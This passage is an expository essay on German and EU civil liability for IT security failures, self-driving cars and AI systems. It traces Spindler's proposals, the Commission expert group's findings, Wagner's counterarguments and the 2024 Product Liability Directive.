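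The act also had no rule on damages. In a 2016 article in *Computer und Recht*, Spindler discussed how the act and the EU's new directive on network security would affect civil liability. A court deciding on compensation can use the statutory duties as a guide to what care § 823(1) requires. It can also award damages under § 823(2) for the breach of a law that protects individuals, and this second approach can cover purely financial loss. But it is unclear whether a duty to keep the power supply running protects each customer individually or only the public. Spindler's 2007 proposal would have written the link between security standards and civil proof into the statute.

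He later returned to the subject from the perspective of company law. *Cybersecurity als Unternehmensleitungsaufgabe*, by Spindler, Schmidt-Versteyl and colleagues, collects their papers from an October 2020 conference on cybersecurity as a task for company management. By then a cyberattack could lead to claims by outsiders against the company and by the company against its own directors.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

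The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes much closer to what Spindler had proposed. This regulation applies directly in every member state and covers products with digital elements, from operating systems to networked toys. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also deal with flaws discovered later and provide security updates, usually free of charge, for a support period of normally at least five years.

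The regulation sets essential requirements and leaves the detail to European standards. A product that follows the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to meet those requirements, as in Spindler's plan. The manufacturer of an operating system may assess its own product if it applies such standards in full, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. For most ordinary products, the manufacturer's own assessment is enough.

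Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties would have helped the online shop before the attack, since a manufacturer that has to supply patches cannot simply publish a warning. But fines go to the state, and the regulation does not give the shop its own claim for damages. The shop still has to sue under the Civil Code, and a German court must decide whether the regulation counts as a law that protects individuals like the shop's owner.

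## Liability for robots and AI, 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Spindler asked in *Computer und Recht* whether robots, artificial intelligence and self-driving cars called for new categories of liability. He drew on a contrast between liability for carelessness and the strict liability that German law has long imposed on road traffic. An online shop that hackers take offline can recover its losses only from somebody who was careless, while a cyclist knocked down by a car can recover from the car's keeper even if nobody was. He worked through the question for self-driving cars in the slides for a talk in Würzburg, *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge* (2016).

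According to Spindler, the programmers of such a car do not fix its every reaction in advance. Its software can adapt to new surroundings and learn the driver's preferences, but it cannot fundamentally reprogram itself or change its basic goals. In his view, programmers had never been able to write perfect software, and learning systems made this problem much worse because people can foresee only part of what they will do.

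### One crash and four possible defendants

Suppose a nursing service keeps a self-driving car, and one of its nurses is at the wheel. At dusk the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, and the car turns across his path. He breaks a hip. The camera software came from a supplier.

If a nursing service's self-driving car injures a cyclist, he will claim from the service or its insurer, because the service is the car's keeper. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), he has to prove only that the car injured him while in operation. Force majeure would excuse the keeper, but it covers only outside events, such as a landslide, and not a fault in the car's software. Spindler saw no reason in principle to give up this rule for self-driving cars. The rule was originally adopted because keepers used a dangerous technology that nobody fully controlled, and this is just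 as true of the software. The cyclist can do hardly anything to protect himself, whereas the keeper decides whether to use the technology.

In return, § 12 of the Act caps what the keeper owes. For an ordinary car, the limits per accident are €5 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. Since 2017, the limits have been €10 million and €2 million where an automated driving function caused the harm. The legislature extended these higher limits to autonomous vehicles in 2021. To recover losses above the cap, a cyclist has to show fault under § 823 of the Civil Code, which has no cap.

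The nurse is liable only if she was careless, but § 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that she was unless she proves otherwise. If she blamed the software, Spindler thought she could escape liability if she had taken every reasonable precaution, such as updating the system before the journey and watching it on the road. This would be harder if the car had steered wrongly the week before. She would have to prove that the software was faulty, and prima facie evidence would probably help the cyclist.

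A driver who must be ready to intervene at every moment gains little from a self-driving car, and Spindler pointed out that such a duty would in effect rule out autonomous driving. He suggested applying the rule for people who share a task, under which each may normally trust the others to do their part. A 2017 amendment partly settled the matter by allowing drivers to turn their attention away while an automated function is on, as long as they stay alert enough to take over when necessary. The car must also record when and where control passes between driver and system, which shows who was driving but not why the software made a mistake.

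The cyclist can also sue the car's manufacturer. The no-fault product liability statute applies whether or not software itself counts as a product, because this software is part of a car. The nurse can also use the statute if she is hurt, whereas the keeper's strict liability does not protect the person driving. A private owner's claim for the wrecked car itself would be doubtful, because the statute covers damage only to things other than the defective product. Spindler thought that whether the steering system was separate from the rest of the car depended on the car's construction.

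Under § 823 the manufacturer's duties grow with the danger, so Spindler set them especially high here. But the manufacturer is not liable under § 823 for dangers that nobody could have foreseen, which leaves a considerable gap in liability for systems that learn. The manufacturer's duty to monitor its cars after the sale may conflict with data protection, because it would have to collect data about people's journeys. Spindler left open whether the manufacturer must keep supplying updates after its contractual duty to do so ends. The cyclist has to prove a defect, and most of the evidence is inside the car.

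The supplier of the camera software is liable as a producer for its own component, as a supplier of faulty maps would be. To recover what it has paid the cyclist, the car manufacturer has to prove that the supplier's component caused the crash. Spindler proposed that the car keep log files for this purpose, and he also expected manufacturers to audit their suppliers closely. The logs matter more to the companies disputing who should pay than to the cyclist, who can rely on the keeper's liability.

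### Reform outside road traffic

Spindler took the mass adoption of cars under strict liability as evidence that the rule was right. He accepted, for the early phases of industrialisation, the objection that strict liability slows a promising technology by making its first users pay for its early faults. With cars, liability caps limit the burden, and insurers pool the claims, learn from them and can put pressure on manufacturers. He concluded that the situation was much better for self-driving cars than for IT security.

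Spindler called for reform in areas without strict liability. If a cleaning robot in a shopping centre knocks a customer over, for example, she has to prove that the centre or somebody else was careless and that this caused her injury, even though hardware, software and people all contributed. Spindler usually proposed reversing this burden of proof and requiring technical logs. For technologies that nobody fully controls, he favoured a mix of public supervision, liability and technical standards, and referred to his 2007 report on IT security.

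In April 2018 a conference in Münster took up these questions for the EU. Spindler contributed the chapter *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things* to the resulting book, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). In their introduction, the editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), argue that product liability is not enough on its own. Many risks depend on how, and how much, people use a system, and a victim can hardly trace them to a defect. The editors also doubt that unpredictable behaviour should excuse the operator, who creates the risk by running the system and benefits from it. They refer readers to Spindler's chapter on this issue.

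### The Commission's expert group

The European Commission had just set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. According to an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), the group had two branches, and its report on new technologies became a basis for later EU work. CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists Spindler among the fifteen members of the branch that wrote the report. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) presents the branch's 34 key findings. These are joint findings and can't be credited to Spindler alone, although several are close to what he had said in Würzburg.

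The group thought that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but victims of new technology could still receive less compensation than people harmed in a similar way by a human or a conventional machine. The group recommended strict liability for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm outside private surroundings, such as robots in public spaces. Users of less dangerous technology would be liable only for fault, and would have duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it.

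The group defines an operator as the party that controls the risk of an operation and benefits from it. The cleaning robot may have two operators. The shopping centre is the "frontend operator" because it decides when and where the robot runs. A company that continuously defines the robot's features and supports it over the internet is the "backend operator". Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control over the risk.

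Manufacturers would be strictly liable for defects, including those that appeared after the sale while the manufacturer still controlled updates. The group also rejected the development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

Much of the report is about proof. It recommends that manufacturers equip their products to keep logs where this is proportionate. If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume what the victim would have needed it to prove, unless the defendant rebuts this. If someone breaks a safety rule, including one on cybersecurity, and the harm is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent, the burden of proof should shift to them. If several companies jointly supply a fire alarm, its sensor and its software, and the victim can show that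 one of these failed but not which, all of the companies should be liable.

The group also recommended that a firm using an autonomous system in place of an employee be liable for it as it would be for the employee. In Germany the victim's claim could then fail, because the firm might use the employer's defence under § 831 of the Civil Code by arguing that it had chosen and supervised the robot with care.

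### Manufacturers or operators

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which Spindler analysed in *Computer und Recht* in 2021, contained supervision and technical standards, two of the three parts of his mix, but gave injured people no claim for damages. In September 2022 the Commission also proposed two directives, one on defective products and one on AI, which concentrated on manufacturers.

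Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law and of law and economics at Humboldt University in Berlin, strongly welcomed this choice. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) argues that if liability is meant to prevent harm, it should fall on the party that can make the system safer. The driver of an ordinary car controls its speed and direction, but the user of a fully autonomous car is a passenger, and bus passengers don't have to pay when the bus crashes. The manufacturer programmed the system and can keep improving it through updates.

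Wagner concedes that operators can reduce accidents by using the system less. He does not think this requires strict operator liability, because a manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can charge more to customers who use the system more, as motor insurers already do. Operators would also remain liable for fault, and under any existing strict liability rule for their type of machine.

Spindler concluded that the same proposals did not go far enough, and he argued for a stricter model of liability. In *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described the product liability proposal as seemingly revolutionary because it treated software as a product. The AI proposal mainly made causation easier to prove and otherwise relied on national law.

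Spindler and Wagner disagreed less about cars than this suggests, since Wagner expects the existing strict liability of keepers to apply to autonomous cars as well. They differed on how much the operator's choices matter. Spindler had justified the keeper's liability partly by the keeper's decision to use the technology, while Wagner treats that decision as something the manufacturer's price can influence. Wagner's argument is convincing for a closed system that one company supplies and updates, but less so for the cleaning robot, because the shopping centre decides whether to run it at night or among the Saturday crowds, and an hourly price would not reflect that choice.

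Product liability also requires a defect. If a well-designed robot still causes an accident, the victim bears the loss unless an operator is strictly liable or somebody was careless.

### The robot as defendant

A more radical idea is to make the machine itself liable. The European Parliament suggested in a 2017 resolution that the most advanced robots might eventually receive a legal status of their own. The best argument for this is the same as for treating companies as legal persons, which is that creditors find it convenient to have a single debtor with its own assets. This argument does not depend on robots having minds. Legislators could require an autonomous system to be listed in a public register, hold a minimum amount of capital and carry insurance. The firms that built and ran it would own shares in it and divide its earnings and losses in proportion. A victim could then sue one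 defendant without first finding out which firm had made the mistake.

Wagner replies that a robot without money would let manufacturers and operators escape liability at the victim's expense. If they have to fund or insure the robot, they still end up paying, and the victim bears any loss above the robot's capital or insurance limit. Legislators who want to limit liability can cap it directly, as the Road Traffic Act does.

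In the Würzburg talk, Spindler directed every claim at a person or a company, and the expert group found legal personality for robots and AI unnecessary. Supporters of legal personality could answer that the group had shown only that victims can do without it, and that some claims might still be cheaper to bring against a single defendant.

### Objections to the expert group's report

Other critics agreed with the group that strict liability had a place, but disagreed with its division by risk. A doctor using diagnostic software could not tell from the report which kind of liability she faced, and might find out only when a court decided her case. These critics also thought the group's emphasis on public spaces seemed arbitrary, since a faulty appliance can burn down a private house with guests inside. Software that doesn't control a moving machine can also cause severe harm, for example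 by trading on financial markets.

They also had doubts about logs, which Spindler had also recommended. A company can hand over all the data and so avoid the reversed burden of proof. The victim then has to pay an engineer to find and interpret the relevant part, which is not worthwhile for a small claim. They argued too that making both the operator and the manufacturer strictly liable gives the victim more people to sue without making it clear whom to sue first. They wanted legislators to make one party pay first for each class of technology, normally the party that controls the risk and benefits from it.

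Spindler had defended a similar rule for cars, under which the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer and leave the companies to settle the rest. Outside road traffic, he relied more on easing the victim's burden of proof, which the critics thought insufficient. Their own proposal would take time, however, because, as Lohsse and colleagues note, sector rules always lag behind the technology while legislators assess and debate the risk. A general rule applies to new machines immediately, but somebody has to decide which of them are dangerous enough to be covered.

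### The law since 2022

The EU has kept to manufacturer liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

After the nursing service's crash, the cyclist could therefore sue the supplier of the camera software as well as the car manufacturer, without disputing whether code is a product. The court would have to consider the car's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer is also liable if a defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. This answers much of the question Spindler left open in 2016. The owner of the wrecked car cannot claim compensation for it under the directive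 if the manufacturer had built in the faulty component.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. These rules are close to the expert group's recommendations. However, the directive keeps the development risk defence, which the group had wanted to abolish, while letting member states depart from that defence.

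The AI Liability Directive would have eased claims against careless operators as well as manufacturers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. The customer knocked over by the cleaning robot can sue its manufacturer under the new product liability rules, but to claim against the shopping centre under § 823, she still has to prove that it was careless.

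Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. The German government approved its bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. The existing statute, from 1989, caps liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million and makes victims bear the first €500 of damage to their property, neither of which the directive allows.
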